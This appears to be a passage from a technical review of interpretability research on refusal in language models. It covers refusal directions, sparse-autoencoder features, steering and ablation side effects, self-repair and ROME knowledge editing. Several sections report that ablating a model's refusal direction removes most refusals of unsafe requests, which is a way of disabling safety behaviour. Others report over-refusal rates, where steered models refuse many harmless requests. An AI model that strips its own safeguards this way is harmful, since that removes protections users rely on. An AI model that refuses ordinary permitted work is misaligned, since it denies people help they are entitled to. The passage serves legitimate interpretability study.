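Joad and colleagues computed a separate direction for each of 11 kinds of refusal. Seven kinds involve unsafe or inappropriate requests, such as hate speech or help with a crime. The other four involve requests that a model can't properly answer, because they are incomplete, have no definite answer, need an ability the model lacks, or treat it as a person.

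In Gemma-2-9B, the cosine similarity between two of these directions was typically 0.4 to 0.6. The directions for hate speech and crime were much closer, at 0.92. When Joad and colleagues estimated the direction for one kind several times from different prompts, the estimates usually had cosine similarities above 0.95 with each other, so sampling noise can't explain the differences between kinds.

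However, a cosine near 0.5 is weak evidence that two kinds of refusal have anything in common, because ten of the 11 directions start from the average of the same harmless prompts. If the averages for two unrelated kinds of request are as far from each other as each is from the harmless average, the three points form an equilateral triangle. The two directions are then 60° apart, which gives a cosine of 0.5.

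Unrelated directions may also look similar by chance near the end of the prompt, where researchers usually measure refusal. Reblitz-Richardson found that activations there effectively vary along only 8 to 15 dimensions in four other models. In three of them, the cosine between unrelated directions reached 0.41 to 0.51 in the top 5% of cases, far above the overlap expected by chance in a full residual stream.

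The steering results are better evidence of a shared component. Adding any of the 11 directions usually made a model refuse more harmful requests and also more harmless ones (over-refusal). At the highest strengths, Gemma refused almost everything, so the directions were bound to look alike, and intermediate strengths are more informative. At one of these, the crime direction made Gemma refuse 98% of harmful requests and 66% of harmless ones. The direction for requests that treat the model as a person was weaker but produced nearly the same trade-off. With it, Gemma refused 95% of harmful requests and 38% of harmless ones at the same strength, and 100% and 66% at twice that strength.

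There was one clear exception. In Qwen-7B, the direction for incomplete requests hardly changed either rate.

The directions differed more in the reasons the models gave for refusing. Gemma's refusals cited its limitations as an AI with the direction for being treated as a person, but mostly said that it didn't understand with the direction for incomplete requests. Llama and Qwen showed this pattern less clearly, and the direction for being treated as a person most often made them refuse on safety grounds.

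### Why adding and removing give different results

Removing the safety direction from Gemma stopped most refusals of unsafe requests. But Gemma still refused 34% of the incomplete requests and 45% of the unsupported ones that it had refused before. The corresponding figures were 11% and 38% for Llama, and 15% and 28% for Qwen. The Llama and Qwen figures are harder to interpret because Joad and colleagues chose test prompts that Gemma had refused, and the other two models may have answered some of them even before ablation.

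A shared component could explain why any one refusal direction can cause refusals, yet removing one leaves some refusals in place. Suppose an activation has three coordinates: a shared refusal component, a component for unsafe requests and a component for incomplete requests. Unsafe requests average (4, 4, 0), incomplete requests average (4, 0, 4) and ordinary requests average (0, 0, 0). Scaled to unit length, the two refusal directions are (0.71, 0.71, 0) and (0.71, 0, 0.71), with a cosine of 0.5.

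Adding 10 units of either direction raises the shared component by 7.1. If later layers refuse whenever that component is large, both additions have the same effect. Ablating the safety direction reduces the average unsafe request to zero but changes the average incomplete request from (4, 0, 4) to (2, −2, 4). The incomplete request keeps half of its shared component, which could be enough to cause some refusals.

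One pair of directions doesn't fit this example well. XSTest, a benchmark for over-refusal, pairs unsafe requests with harmless ones that sound similar. The XSTest direction had a cosine of −0.06 with the direction for incomplete requests, yet adding enough of either made Gemma refuse nearly everything. If the two directions share a large component, their other components must cancel its contribution to the dot product. Otherwise, Gemma has more than one way to trigger a refusal.

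Wang, Miehling and colleagues (2026), in *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models*, studied a different kind of refusal by instructing models to decline everything, including harmless science questions. One direction was enough to control refusals of harmful requests, and using up to five added little. But removing those directions did little to stop refusals under the blanket instruction. When the researchers removed five directions extracted specifically for these general refusals, Llama-3.1-8B still refused and Qwen2.5-3B often became incoherent.

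They suggest that Qwen's general refusals may be entangled with its general abilities. Deleting five random directions of similar size would help test this. The extraction method may also have caused the failure in Llama, since the directions for general refusal came from completed responses, while those for harmful requests came from the prompts.

Refusals of harmful requests may not share a direction across all languages either. Earlier researchers found nearly parallel refusal directions across languages, but *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* (2026) reports that this doesn't hold for every language. The Belarusian direction was close to the English one, but the Bashkir direction was almost orthogonal to it, with a cosine of about −0.01. The Bashkir refusal signal also peaked in later layers, so comparing languages at a single layer can make refusal look absent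 or different when it only develops later.

### Shared and specialized features

Two directions can differ even if they combine the same features. For example, if one combines two orthogonal features in the ratio 3 to 1 and the other in the ratio 1 to 3, their cosine similarity is (3 × 1 + 1 × 3)/10 = 0.6.

Joad and colleagues used sparse autoencoders to look for features shared by different kinds of refusal. For each kind, they ranked features by how much more often they were active on refused harmful prompts than on answered harmless ones. Many features ranked highly for all 11 kinds, and they propose that these form a shared core. Others ranked highly for only one or a few, such as features for requests to transcribe audio. Steering with ten of the top features reproduced the usual trade-off between refusal and over-refusal, while steering with random features had much weaker effects.

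The size of the core is uncertain. Joad and colleagues compared lists of the top 1,000 features out of 16,384. For one layer, they report that all 11 lists share 882 features and that two of the lists share only 731, but these figures can't both be right. Even a large overlap might be partly artificial. A sparse autoencoder activates few features on any one prompt, so many of the top 1,000 may have hardly differed between refused and answered prompts, in which case their ranking means little.

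The meaning of a feature can also depend on the prompts used to interpret it. A language model labeled the same feature "Missing-input/external-content requests" on the combined data and "Malware and doxxing requests" on prompts about crime.

Yeo, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, found a similar division between shared and specialized features in Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B. They identified features that affected refusal for each of seven categories of harm. Seven features in Gemma and ten in Llama appeared in every category. Changing these shared features affected refusal more than changing the specialized ones, even in the specialized features' own categories.

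One proposal is that specialized features detect particular harms, such as violence or drugs, and then activate common refusal features. Consistent with this, suppressing harm features reduced refusal feature activity by 48% in Gemma and 51% in Llama, compared with 5% and 19% for random sets of features. The two groups of features are distinct, but refusal depends on detecting harm. Damaging one feature can therefore affect another even if the two don't overlap.

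### A cone of directions

The simplest cone is the quarter of a plane between two perpendicular arrows, which contains every direction made by combining them in non-negative amounts. Higher-dimensional cones add more arrows, each perpendicular to all the others. Wollschläger and colleagues fitted such cones so that every direction inside them would control refusal. They excluded negative amounts because subtracting one arrow could work against the others.

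They found cones of up to five dimensions in every model they tested, but control over refusal weakened as they added dimensions. Larger Qwen models supported cones with more dimensions, possibly because they have more room for orthogonal directions. The residual stream has 5,120 dimensions in the 14-billion-parameter model and 1,536 in the smallest.

A cone doesn't imply several separate mechanisms, because a model with one underlying refusal direction could also produce a cone that gets weaker with more dimensions. Suppose later layers determine refusal from a single direction, w = (0.71, 0.71). The directions (1, 0) and (0, 1) are orthogonal, but each has a cosine of 0.71 with w. Adding either one increases the component along w, and ablating either one from a refused request such as (4, 4) halves that component. Five orthogonal directions arranged evenly around w would each have a cosine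 of 1/√5, or 0.45, so each would have a weaker effect.

Wollschläger and colleagues also fitted all their directions to the same target responses. They acknowledge that this may have limited how distinct the mechanisms could be.

### Orthogonal directions can still affect each other

Deleting the refusal direction r leaves the component along an orthogonal direction v unchanged at the point of deletion. But a later layer may read r and write along v, in which case deleting r changes the component along v from that layer onward.

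Suppose an activation has a component of 6 along r and 1 along v, and the next layer adds half of the r component to v. The component along v rises to 4. If a researcher first ablates r, the layer adds nothing to v, and the component along v stays at 1. Ablating r therefore removes three quarters of the later component along v, even though the two directions are orthogonal.

Wollschläger and colleagues observed this kind of effect in real models. They fitted a refusal direction orthogonal to the difference-in-means direction. Ablating either direction reduced how strongly later layers expressed the other, measured by the cosine between the activations and that other direction.

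They therefore proposed a stricter condition, representational independence. Two directions are representationally independent if ablating either one leaves the other's expression unchanged in every layer examined. They found several refusal directions that nearly met this condition, although each new one tended to control refusal less well. Ablating several together had a larger effect than ablating one, which suggests they contribute separately to refusal.

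Wollschläger and colleagues enforced this condition only at the last token of harmful prompts, so two directions that meet it might still interact at other tokens or on other prompts. Independent signals can also influence the same later decision.

Even if the refusal direction were orthogonal to every direction a model uses for arithmetic, ablating it could still change activations along those directions in later layers. To find out, researchers would have to measure those activations with and without ablation.

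### Recognizing harm and deciding to refuse

Zhao and colleagues, in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, distinguished a model's representation of harmfulness from its tendency to refuse. Activations at the end of the user's request grouped by whether the request was harmful, while activations a few tokens later, at the end of the full prompt, grouped by whether the model would refuse. At that later point, a harmful request that the model would answer resembled an ordinary harmless one. They also reported that the harmfulness direction varied more between categories of risk than the refusal direction did.

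In a causal test, researchers added a question to harmless requests, asking the models whether the request could cause harm. The models normally answered "No". Adding the harmfulness direction changed the answer to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally left it at "No".

The change to "Certainly" is good evidence that the harmfulness direction does more than produce refusals, since refusals rarely begin with that word. The result for the refusal direction is weaker evidence, because if that direction simply makes negative words more likely, the answer would stay at "No" even if the model's judgment had changed. One reader also objected that "No" isn't a true refusal, since a model that refused would decline to answer. Zhao and colleagues replied that "refusal direction" is mainly a name for what the direction does, and that it may make refusal wording more likely without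 representing a decision to decline. Asking whether the request is safe would be a useful check, because "No" would then mean that the request is harmful.

The harmfulness result may not hold for every model. Reblitz-Richardson found that adding a harmfulness direction reversed 33% of judgments in Qwen2.5-14B, but an initial effect in Llama-3.1-8B disappeared in a controlled repeat with directions of equal length.

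Joad and colleagues used another way to separate harmfulness from refusal. They also computed directions from harmful prompts that the model had answered and harmless prompts that it had refused. The table shows the cosine similarities between three of the resulting directions in Gemma.

| One direction | Other direction | Cosine |
|---|---|---|
| Refused harmful minus answered harmless | Refused harmful minus answered harmful | 0.47 |
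| Refused harmful minus answered harmless | Refused harmless minus answered harmless | 0.10 |
| Refused harmful minus answered harmful | Refused harmless minus answered harmless | 0.28 |

The last row compares refusal among harmful prompts with refusal among harmless ones. If refusal had a single direction, this cosine should be close to 1. Noise in the estimates lowers it, but correcting for their measured reliability raises it only to about 0.34. The cosine may also be low because the harmful prompts Gemma answered were less obviously harmful than those it refused, so subtracting them leaves some harmfulness in the direction.

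The middle row suggests that the usual difference between harmful and harmless prompts has little to do with needless refusals. But Joad and colleagues had few examples of needless refusals, and the direction for them was less stable than the others. *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (2026) reports that activations for needless refusals vary along more dimensions than those for refusals of harmful requests. A single direction could therefore summarize needless refusals poorly, although the extra dimensions could also come from more varied prompts.

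### Are the weights for safety separate from the useful ones?

Directions describe a model's activations, but researchers can also look for the weights that produce a behavior. *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications* (Wei, Huang and colleagues, 2024) scored the weights of Llama 2 chat models by their importance for refusing harmful requests and, separately, for following ordinary instructions.

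Removing the weights with the highest safety scores from the 7-billion-parameter model lowered its average accuracy on six general tests from 58% to about 35%. Random guessing would score 37.5% on this mix of two-choice and four-choice tests, so the model had lost essentially all the ability they measured. Many of the weights most important for refusal were therefore also important for the general abilities. This is unsurprising, since a model has to understand a request and write a sentence to refuse it.

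Wei and colleagues then removed only weights that mattered for safety but not for ordinary instructions, less than 3% of the total. Refusal still weakened severely, while average accuracy stayed above 50%. They describe the loss of accuracy as mild, but a fall from 58% to 50% would remove 8 of the 20.5 points by which the original model scored above guessing. A related method that removed combinations of weights kept accuracy at 58% in one case.

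These results show that refusal depends on some weights that general abilities need much less. They don't show that refusal is stored only there, because the selection left out weights that matter for both. The weights important for safety and those important for general abilities overlapped less in feed-forward layers than in attention layers. Freezing the important safety weights during further training didn't reliably preserve refusal, which suggests that changes to other weights can bypass them.

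### What damage can reveal about storage

Ablating the refusal direction could impair another ability even if the model stores the two separately. The ability may only depend on refusal as an input, as refusal depends on detecting harm. The extracted direction may also include unrelated information. Or setting the component along that direction to zero may produce activations unlike any the model encountered in training, in which case any deletion of similar size might do the same damage.

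An ability can survive ablation even if the model doesn't store it separately from refusal. The test may be too easy or too short to detect the damage. The direction may have been nearly absent from the model's activations on the test prompts, so that ablation removed almost nothing. Or other parts of the model may have compensated, which researchers call self-repair.

*The Hydra Effect* (2023) describes self-repair in models recalling facts. When researchers disabled one attention layer, another attention layer had a larger effect on the answer than before and made up for part of the loss. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) reports the same effect in several models after disabling individual attention heads, the units within an attention layer. The compensation was incomplete and varied from case to case. The damage caused by removing a component can therefore understate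 its importance.

*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) argues that this compensation is already present before anything is removed. Suppose one neuron adds 10 points to the score of the correct answer, and a later neuron responds by subtracting 3, for a combined contribution of 7. Removing the first neuron also stops the second from subtracting its 3 points, so the score falls by 7 instead of 10. The smaller drop makes it look as though the second neuron started compensating only after the removal.

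Ahmad and colleagues changed the signal from one or two important neurons in steps while four models answered true-or-false questions. Of 81 later components, 68 responded roughly in proportion to the change, with 52 opposing the signal and 16 reinforcing it. A backup that switches on only after a failure would instead stay constant until the signal fell below some level. They chose components that promote or suppress words for true and false, so the proportions may not apply to other components or tasks.

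Refusal may also have backup features. Joad and colleagues cite Prakash and colleagues (2026), who found refusal features that stay dormant unless earlier ones are suppressed. Ablating the same direction in every layer prevents later layers from restoring it, but they can still compensate along other directions.

Researchers can't rule out every alternative explanation with one experiment, but several controls narrow the possibilities.

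| Control | What it helps to rule out |
|---|---|
| Delete other directions that remove an equally large component | Any deletion of that size would do the same damage |
| Remove the component in steps | The loss is unrelated to how much was removed |
| Set the component to its usual value instead of zero | Unusual activations caused the damage |
| Measure the component on the test prompts | There was almost nothing to remove |
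| Damage the ability by a known amount | The test is too insensitive to detect a loss |
| Compare later layers before and after ablation | Other components hid the loss |
| Restore the component only while the model performs the task | The loss came from another part of the edit |

Reblitz-Richardson used two of these controls in Llama-3.1-8B. Ablating the refusal direction lowered the model's accuracy at moral judgment from 0.75 to 0.604, and removing more of the direction consistently lowered it further. Matched random ablations left accuracy at 0.747 ± 0.007. The loss is therefore very unlikely to be a general effect of ablation.

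Llama may have lost moral judgment while OLMo-3 didn't because Llama's refusals draw on broader moral content. Reblitz-Richardson measured this by swapping parts of the activations between closely matched requests. In Llama, swapping only the part that represents moral content reproduced 85% of the full swap's effect on refusal and 79% of its effect on judgment. In OLMo, the figures were 24% and 66%, though the gap between them is uncertain with only 42 pairs of requests. Reblitz-Richardson argues that Llama also determines whether to refuse at an earlier layer, so that ablation disturbs the moral content too.

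Even so, the moral content and the refusal direction could be separate in Llama if later layers use the refusal direction as a signal that something is wrong. To test this, researchers could ablate the refusal direction and then restore only the moral content that later layers normally receive. If moral judgment recovered while refusal stayed weak, the moral content and the refusal direction would be at least partly separable.

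## Why can strengthening a feature do more damage than removing one?

Strengthening a feature can do more damage than removing one because it shifts the model's activations by a large amount on every input, including inputs where the feature plays no part, while ablation removes only what is already there. A large enough shift moves activations outside the range that later layers were trained on, which can ruin the model's answers whatever the feature represents. A large drop in performance after strengthening refusal is therefore poor evidence that refusal in particular shares anything with general ability.

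### Making a model refuse more

In *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders*, O'Brien, Majercak and colleagues (2024) tried to make Microsoft's small chat model Phi-3 Mini safer by strengthening refusal instead of removing it. They used a sparse autoencoder to find a feature that made the model refuse more, then held that feature at a high fixed value on every input.

They measured refusals on WildGuard, a collection of safe and unsafe requests, some disguised as role-play or hypothetical scenarios. The table shows the results, in percent, for two strengths, one only 20% higher than the other.

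| Measure | Original model | Milder setting | Stronger setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe WildGuard requests refused | 58.3 | 90.7 | 96.0 |
| Safe WildGuard requests refused | 6.0 | 40.6 | 68.4 |
| MMLU | 68.8 | 58.6 | 36.0 |
| TruthfulQA | 65.0 | 60.1 | 53.8 |
| GSM8K | 82.5 | 70.0 | 35.6 |

The milder setting produced most of the gain in safety and lowered scores by about 10 points on MMLU and 12.5 on GSM8K. The stronger setting raised refusals of unsafe requests by another 5 points but lowered scores by another 23 points on MMLU and 34 on GSM8K. Guessing earns 25% on MMLU, so with the stronger setting the model had lost three quarters of its advantage over guessing. When Arditi and colleagues ablated the refusal direction, the largest model in each family lost at most about 1.5 points on either test.

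Instructing Phi-3 Mini to be careful raised its refusal rate for unsafe requests to 69.5%, a smaller increase than strengthening the feature produced, but left its scores at 68.0% on MMLU and 83.5% on GSM8K.

O'Brien and colleagues found the same pattern in Llama-3.1-8B. Strengthening a refusal feature raised refusals of unsafe WildGuard requests from 59.8% to 80.0%, while MMLU fell from 68.0% to 59.1% and GSM8K from 78.9% to 60.7%. Increasing the strength by another 20% cut GSM8K to 7.1%, but MMLU only to 53.1%. At two fifths of the original strength, GSM8K was slightly higher than in the unmodified model. The damage therefore stays small at low strengths and then rises quickly, especially on problems that take several steps.

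### Why refusals don't explain the lower scores

Refusals don't seem to explain the steered Phi-3 Mini's lower benchmark scores, even though the model refused two thirds of safe requests. O'Brien and colleagues looked for refusals in its benchmark answers and found none. Its scores also fell in every category of MMLU, including mathematics, where a model has no reason to refuse.

The largest losses were in history, with world history falling from 81% to 27%. Marketing also fell by 48 points and high-school computer science by 41, so the model probably wasn't just avoiding wars and atrocities. How far a subject fell also depended on where it started. Professional law lost only 23 points, but it fell from 49% to 26%, about as close to guessing as world history.

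The Llama results are further evidence against over-refusal as the explanation. Llama refused 8.0% of the safe requests in XSTest both before and after O'Brien and colleagues strengthened the feature, but its GSM8K score fell by 18 points. Their main results list 60.65% for XSTest after steering, but this is probably a copying error, because the GSM8K score in the same row is also 60.65% and their appendix gives 8.00% for XSTest.

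On MMLU, the steered Phi-3 Mini answered C far more often than any other option. The correct answers are spread about evenly over the four letters, so a model that always answered C would score about 25%. Suppose the steered model answered C automatically on a share p of the questions and matched its original score of 68.8% on the rest. Its overall score would be 25p + 68.8(1 − p), which equals the observed 36% when p is about 0.75. A bias of that size would account for the whole drop without any loss of knowledge.

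That can't be the only problem, because GSM8K isn't multiple choice and its scores fell even further. But it means the 33-point drop on MMLU may not all reflect lost knowledge.

Damaged output can also distort safety results. *REINS* (Ding, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested several ways of steering two small Qwen models with sparse autoencoders. With some earlier methods, the models seemed safer only because their output had collapsed, not because they had learned to refuse.

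### Strengthening a philosophy feature

O'Brien and colleagues also strengthened a feature for Western philosophy, and the model began to bring philosophy into unrelated answers. When asked for the email address of the Teenage Mutant Ninja Turtles, it described them as the creation of "the artist and philosopher Alan Turing". Strengthening this feature could lower benchmark accuracy even more than strengthening refusal did.

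If the earlier losses had come from a special link between refusal and general ability, strengthening a philosophy feature should have done much less harm. O'Brien and colleagues attribute the damage to feature steering in general. Their philosophy control removes most of the support for their abstract's suggestion that refusal features may be "more deeply entangled with general language model capabilities" than people had thought.

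However, this control uses only one feature, and that feature isn't perfectly neutral. O'Brien and colleagues found the philosophy feature among those active while the model was refusing a dangerous request. In a preliminary test on 250 WildGuard requests, strengthening it raised refusals of safe requests from about 6% to 30% and lowered refusals of unsafe ones from 58% to 34%. The feature may be connected to refusal, or the classifier may have counted rambling philosophical answers as refusals. The experiment therefore can't rule out that strengthening refusal does modest extra damage of its own. Testing for this would require strengthening many unrelated features by the same amount and checking whether refusal does more damage than most of them.

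Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024) had already reported a similar test on Claude 3 Sonnet, using 29 features, most of them related to social bias or politics. The full list, in the *Appendix to “Evaluating Feature Steering”* (Durmus, 2024), also includes a feature for refusal and one for Asian food. For all 29, MMLU accuracy changed little within about the same range of strengths and dropped sharply outside it. Strengthening the refusal feature apparently reduced accuracy no more than strengthening the Asian food feature. Anthropic tried only nine strengths and estimated accuracy from noisy samples, so it could have missed modest differences between features.

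As with refusal ablation, unintended behavior changed even within the range where MMLU scores held steady. Strengthening a feature for awareness of gender bias raised a measure of age bias by 13%. Strengthening a feature for opposition to abortion increased anti-immigration answers by 21.6%, compared with 3.9% for a feature about immigrants taking jobs.

*Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested far more concepts. It compared 23 methods on two Gemma 2 models, using 500 concepts for most methods. Side effects generally grew with the strength of the intervention. Any activation steering method that expressed the concepts more strongly than a well-written prompt also caused more side effects overall.

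Some weak interventions improved scores on unrelated tests. When Yang and colleagues reversed the direction, those gains disappeared or became losses, so what the direction represented must have mattered. A plausible interpretation of all these experiments is that what a feature represents largely determines the side effects of a weak intervention, while a strong enough intervention does general damage whatever the feature represents.

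### Does the autoencoder cause the damage?

A sparse autoencoder rewrites activations imperfectly, so using one could harm a model even when no feature is strengthened. O'Brien and colleagues tested this by passing Phi-3 Mini's activations through the autoencoder without steering. MMLU fell from 68.8% to 66.5%, while TruthfulQA rose from 65.0% to 66.3% and GSM8K rose from 82.5% to 85.7%. Imperfect rewriting therefore explains at most about 2 of the 33 points that the model lost on MMLU at the stronger setting.

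In the steering experiments it should explain even less, because O'Brien and colleagues measured what the autoencoder failed to reproduce and added it back. If a feature with direction f has the value z, and researchers set it to c, the activation becomes

x′ = x + (c − z)f

When c equals z, the activation doesn't change. The autoencoder only supplies the direction and the current value.

The formula also shows that this method closely resembles activation addition. A sparse autoencoder leaves most features at zero on any given token, and the edit adds the same vector, cf, to the activation wherever the refusal feature is inactive (z = 0).

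### What a large push does to an activation

Deleting the feature means setting c to zero, which changes the activation by −zf. Where the feature is inactive, deletion does nothing.

An experiment by O'Brien and colleagues indicates that deleting the refusal feature would have removed little on the benchmarks. They multiplied the feature's existing value instead of fixing it at one value. Multiplying by 100 lowered MMLU by 1.1 points and GSM8K by 0.1. Deletion multiplies the value by zero, a change 99 times smaller and in the opposite direction, so it would probably have had no visible effect. Multiplying by 1,000 left MMLU at 0.3%. Random guessing would score 25%, so the model must have almost entirely stopped giving valid answers.

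Unlike ablation, addition has no natural limit. A large addition can weaken every other feature, even those orthogonal to the strengthened one, because the model rescales activations to a standard length. This rescaling slightly enlarges what remains after ablation, but it usually shrinks the activation's original contents after addition.

Suppose an activation has length 10 and researchers add an orthogonal vector of length 20. The new length is √(10² + 20²) ≈ 22.4. After rescaling, the original activation has only 10/22.4, or 45%, of its former strength.

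| Length of the added vector | Strength left in the original contents |
|---|---|
| 2 | 98% |
| 5 | 89% |
| 10 | 71% |
| 20 | 45% |
| 30 | 32% |

This would explain why small pushes do so little damage and why the damage spreads to subjects unrelated to the feature. O'Brien and colleagues say they measured the loss but did not identify its mechanism. Testing this candidate explanation would require restoring the original contents to full strength while keeping the added vector.

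Strengthening a feature may also do more damage because it pushes activations into combinations of values they don't normally take. *Why Steering Works* (2026) assumes that a model's activations lie near a manifold, a curved surface with far fewer dimensions than the space around it. Adding a vector moves an activation in a straight line, so it soon leaves the surface, and later layers become less reliable the farther away it gets. Anthropic similarly suggests that addition may produce internal states that are "ungrammatical" for the model. Just as a sentence made of familiar words can make no sense, an activation might combine familiar features in a way that never occurred in training.

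Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, found that larger pushes, relative to the usual length of an activation, went with larger increases in prediction error on ordinary text. The rank correlation was 0.82 across four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. Both explanations predict this result, so it doesn't distinguish between them. Comparing pushes of equal length in different directions would be more informative. If distance from the manifold matters, pushes that stay close to it should do less harm than equally long ones that leave it.

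### Subtracting a direction compared with ablating it

The experiments that strengthened refusal mostly used different models and directions from the experiments that removed it. Arditi and colleagues made a closer comparison by using the same direction to weaken refusal in two ways. They either ablated the direction or subtracted the whole difference in means from every activation. The two methods reduced refusals about equally.

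Subtraction and ablation should affect harmless text differently. In the two-coordinate example from the first section, harmful requests averaged 7 along the refusal direction and harmless ones averaged 2. Subtracting the difference of 5 moves the harmful average to 2, which is normal for a harmless request, but it also moves the harmless average to −3, where neither group normally lies. Ablation sets both to zero, so it moves the average harmless request by only 2.

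Arditi and colleagues measured the effect with language-modeling loss, the average of −log(p), where p is the probability the model gives to the actual next token. A higher loss means worse predictions. The table shows the average increase across their 13 models.

| Text | After ablation | After subtraction |
|---|---|---|
| General text, mostly from the web | 0.004 | 0.160 |
| Answers to harmless instructions | 0.010 | 0.093 |
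| The unmodified model's own answers | 0.024 | 0.313 |

An increase in loss of 0.313 means the probability of a typical token fell by about 27%, compared with about 2% for an increase of 0.024. Subtraction raised the loss more than ablation in all 13 models on general text and on the models' own answers. On the answers to harmless instructions, it did so in only nine, and the four exceptions were all Llama models.

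The test on a model's own answers probably exaggerates the damage, because it penalizes any departure from what the original model wrote, including harmless changes of wording. General text is a fairer test, and there too subtracting the direction did much more harm than ablating it, even though Arditi and colleagues ablated it in every layer and subtracted it in only one.

The comparison favors ablation in one respect, because Arditi and colleagues screened their directions for the side effects of ablation but not in the same way for those of subtraction. Ablation does less damage here because the model's activations on harmless text contained little of these directions to remove. Ablation isn't always safe, as Marshall and colleagues found in a recurrent network.

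### Do larger models lose less?

Sprejer, Stanchi and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Performance Gap*, steered Llama models with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters toward 14 styles, such as funny, concise or empathetic. They used an automatic method from the company Goodfire that adjusts several autoencoder features at once. When the steered models reasoned through 171 MMLU questions, accuracy fell from 64.1% to 46.3% in the smaller model and from 85.5% to 73.4% in the larger one. Asking for the same styles in the prompt didn't lower accuracy in either model.

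The larger model lost less accuracy on average, but not in every case. Steering it to be motivational cut its accuracy to 36.3%. The method also set its adjustments separately for each model, so the smaller loss may come from gentler steering rather than from larger models being more robust.

In another experiment, the damage depended heavily on the steering method. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports that one method of steering Llama-3.3-70B toward honesty lowered its MMLU score by 16 points, while another kept it within about 3 points of the original. The first method was supposed to correct only activations that fell short on honesty, but it classed ordinary neutral text as falling short and altered those activations too. Steering can evidently still damage a large model when it changes activations that need no correction.

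Not every study finds a loss this large. *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (2026) reports that steering hardly changed accuracy on MMLU and on TriviaQA, a test of factual recall, with the largest changes typically below 5%. In *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (2026), however, MMLU accuracy fell as researchers strengthened a direction for "evil". The two results are compatible if the first study stayed within the range of steering strengths that Anthropic's experiments suggest models tolerate.

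Staying within that range on multiple-choice tests doesn't necessarily protect other abilities. Raj steered four models toward and away from seven behaviors, including refusal and flattery. For each of the 56 combinations, Raj used the strongest effective setting that kept losses on MMLU and two similar tests within 3 points. GSM8K scores still fell by an average of 10.2 points. Each combination was scored on the same 64 problems, so only 14 of the losses were clear on their own, and the average depends on which 64 problems were used.

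Problems also appeared in longer answers. When Raj subtracted the refusal direction from Llama-3.1-8B, the model failed to finish its reply to 7 of 24 prompts, even with a generous length limit.

Raj tested random directions of the same size, and they had almost no effect on the intended behaviors. But Raj didn't measure their effect on GSM8K scores, so the loss in arithmetic may have nothing to do with refusal, flattery or any of the other behaviors.

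## What do the side effects of editing facts teach?

Editing one fact in a language model usually does little harm elsewhere, but editing thousands can ruin the model. Knowledge editing changes selected weights so that a model states a new fact, for example that the Space Needle is in Paris. The best-studied methods make a change with almost the same mathematical form as ablation, so their side effects help show when such a change does damage. But the most dramatic failures came from an inconsistency in one method's code and from changes that accumulated over many edits, and neither is involved in deleting one direction once.

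### A layer as a store of keys and values

The feed-forward network in each transformer layer has two weight matrices. The first produces a list of neuron values for each token, and the second, W, turns that list into a vector that the layer adds to the residual stream. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) treats the list of neuron values as a key, k, and that vector as a value, v = Wk. When the model processes "Space Needle", the key represents the Space Needle, and the value encodes information about it, such as its location in Seattle.

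They chose these layers based on an experiment that used 1,000 factual statements and GPT-2 XL, a 1.5-billion-parameter model. Adding noise to the subject's name lowered the probability of the correct answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. They then restored one internal value at a time to see which ones raised that probability again. At the last token of the subject's name, restoring a feed-forward output in the middle layers recovered up to 6.6 points, while an attention output recovered only 1.6.

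### How ROME writes a fact

Meng and colleagues' method, Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), gives one key a new value. The key k* represents the subject, averaged over 50 short random texts placed before its name. The new value v* comes from an optimization that searches for an output that makes the model give the new answer. ROME then changes the weights to

W′ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k*)ᵀ

Λ = (v* − Wk*) / (k*ᵀC⁻¹k*)

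The numerator of Λ is the difference between the new value and the old one. C equals KKᵀ, where the columns of K are keys from ordinary text. It measures which neurons tend to be active together, and researchers estimate it from Wikipedia. The change to W has rank one (it is a single column multiplied by a single row), so it can move the layer's output only along Λ.

For the edited subject, W′k* = Wk* + Λ(k*ᵀC⁻¹k*) = v*, as intended. For any other key k, the output changes by

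W′k − Wk = Λ(k*ᵀC⁻¹k)

The number in parentheses measures how much the two keys overlap after a correction for correlated neurons. If it is zero, the edit leaves the other fact alone. Otherwise, the other fact's output moves by a fraction p of the intended change, where

p = (k*ᵀC⁻¹k) / (k*ᵀC⁻¹k*)

Suppose a layer has two neurons and stores three facts, with keys (1, 0), (0.6, 0.8) and (0, 1). We edit the first fact to move its output by 10 units. The table shows how far the other outputs move, depending on which keys we use to calculate C. A minus sign means the output moves the opposite way.

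| Keys included in C | Movement of second fact | Movement of third fact |
|---|---|---|
| None (C left out of the formula) | 6 | 0 |
| First and second | 0 | −7.5 |
| All three | 3.7 | −2.9 |

When C includes only the first two keys, C⁻¹k* is (1, −0.75), which is orthogonal to the second key. The second fact therefore doesn't change, even though its key overlaps with the first by 0.6, but the third fact moves by 7.5 units. When C includes all three keys, C⁻¹k* is (0.82, −0.24), and both of the other facts move somewhat. Two neurons can't keep three keys fully separate, and a real layer that stores more keys than it has neurons will also have some interference.

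A single ROME edit caused little interference between similar facts. Meng and colleagues tested ROME on CounterFact, a collection of 21,919 false statements to edit into models. After an edit, GPT-2 XL gave the new answer a higher probability than the old one in essentially every case and in 96.4% of paraphrases. For similar subjects whose old answer was still correct, it gave that answer the higher probability 78.1% of the time before editing and 75.4% afterwards. When the researchers instead fine-tuned one layer on the same statements, that figure fell to 40.4%.

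These tests covered one edit at a time and didn't measure general abilities. Meng and colleagues describe ROME as a tool for studying how models store knowledge and say they didn't intend it for large-scale use.

### Early signs of wider damage

Later researchers tested longer series of edits and a broader range of abilities. In *Model Editing Harms General Abilities of Large Language Models*, Gu, Xu and colleagues (2024) applied four editing methods to three models and measured eight unrelated abilities, including arithmetic, summarization and recognizing sentiment in text. With ROME, scores fluctuated and tended to fall as edits accumulated. With Knowledge Neurons, a method that alters individual neurons linked to a fact, a single edit brought nearly every score close to zero.

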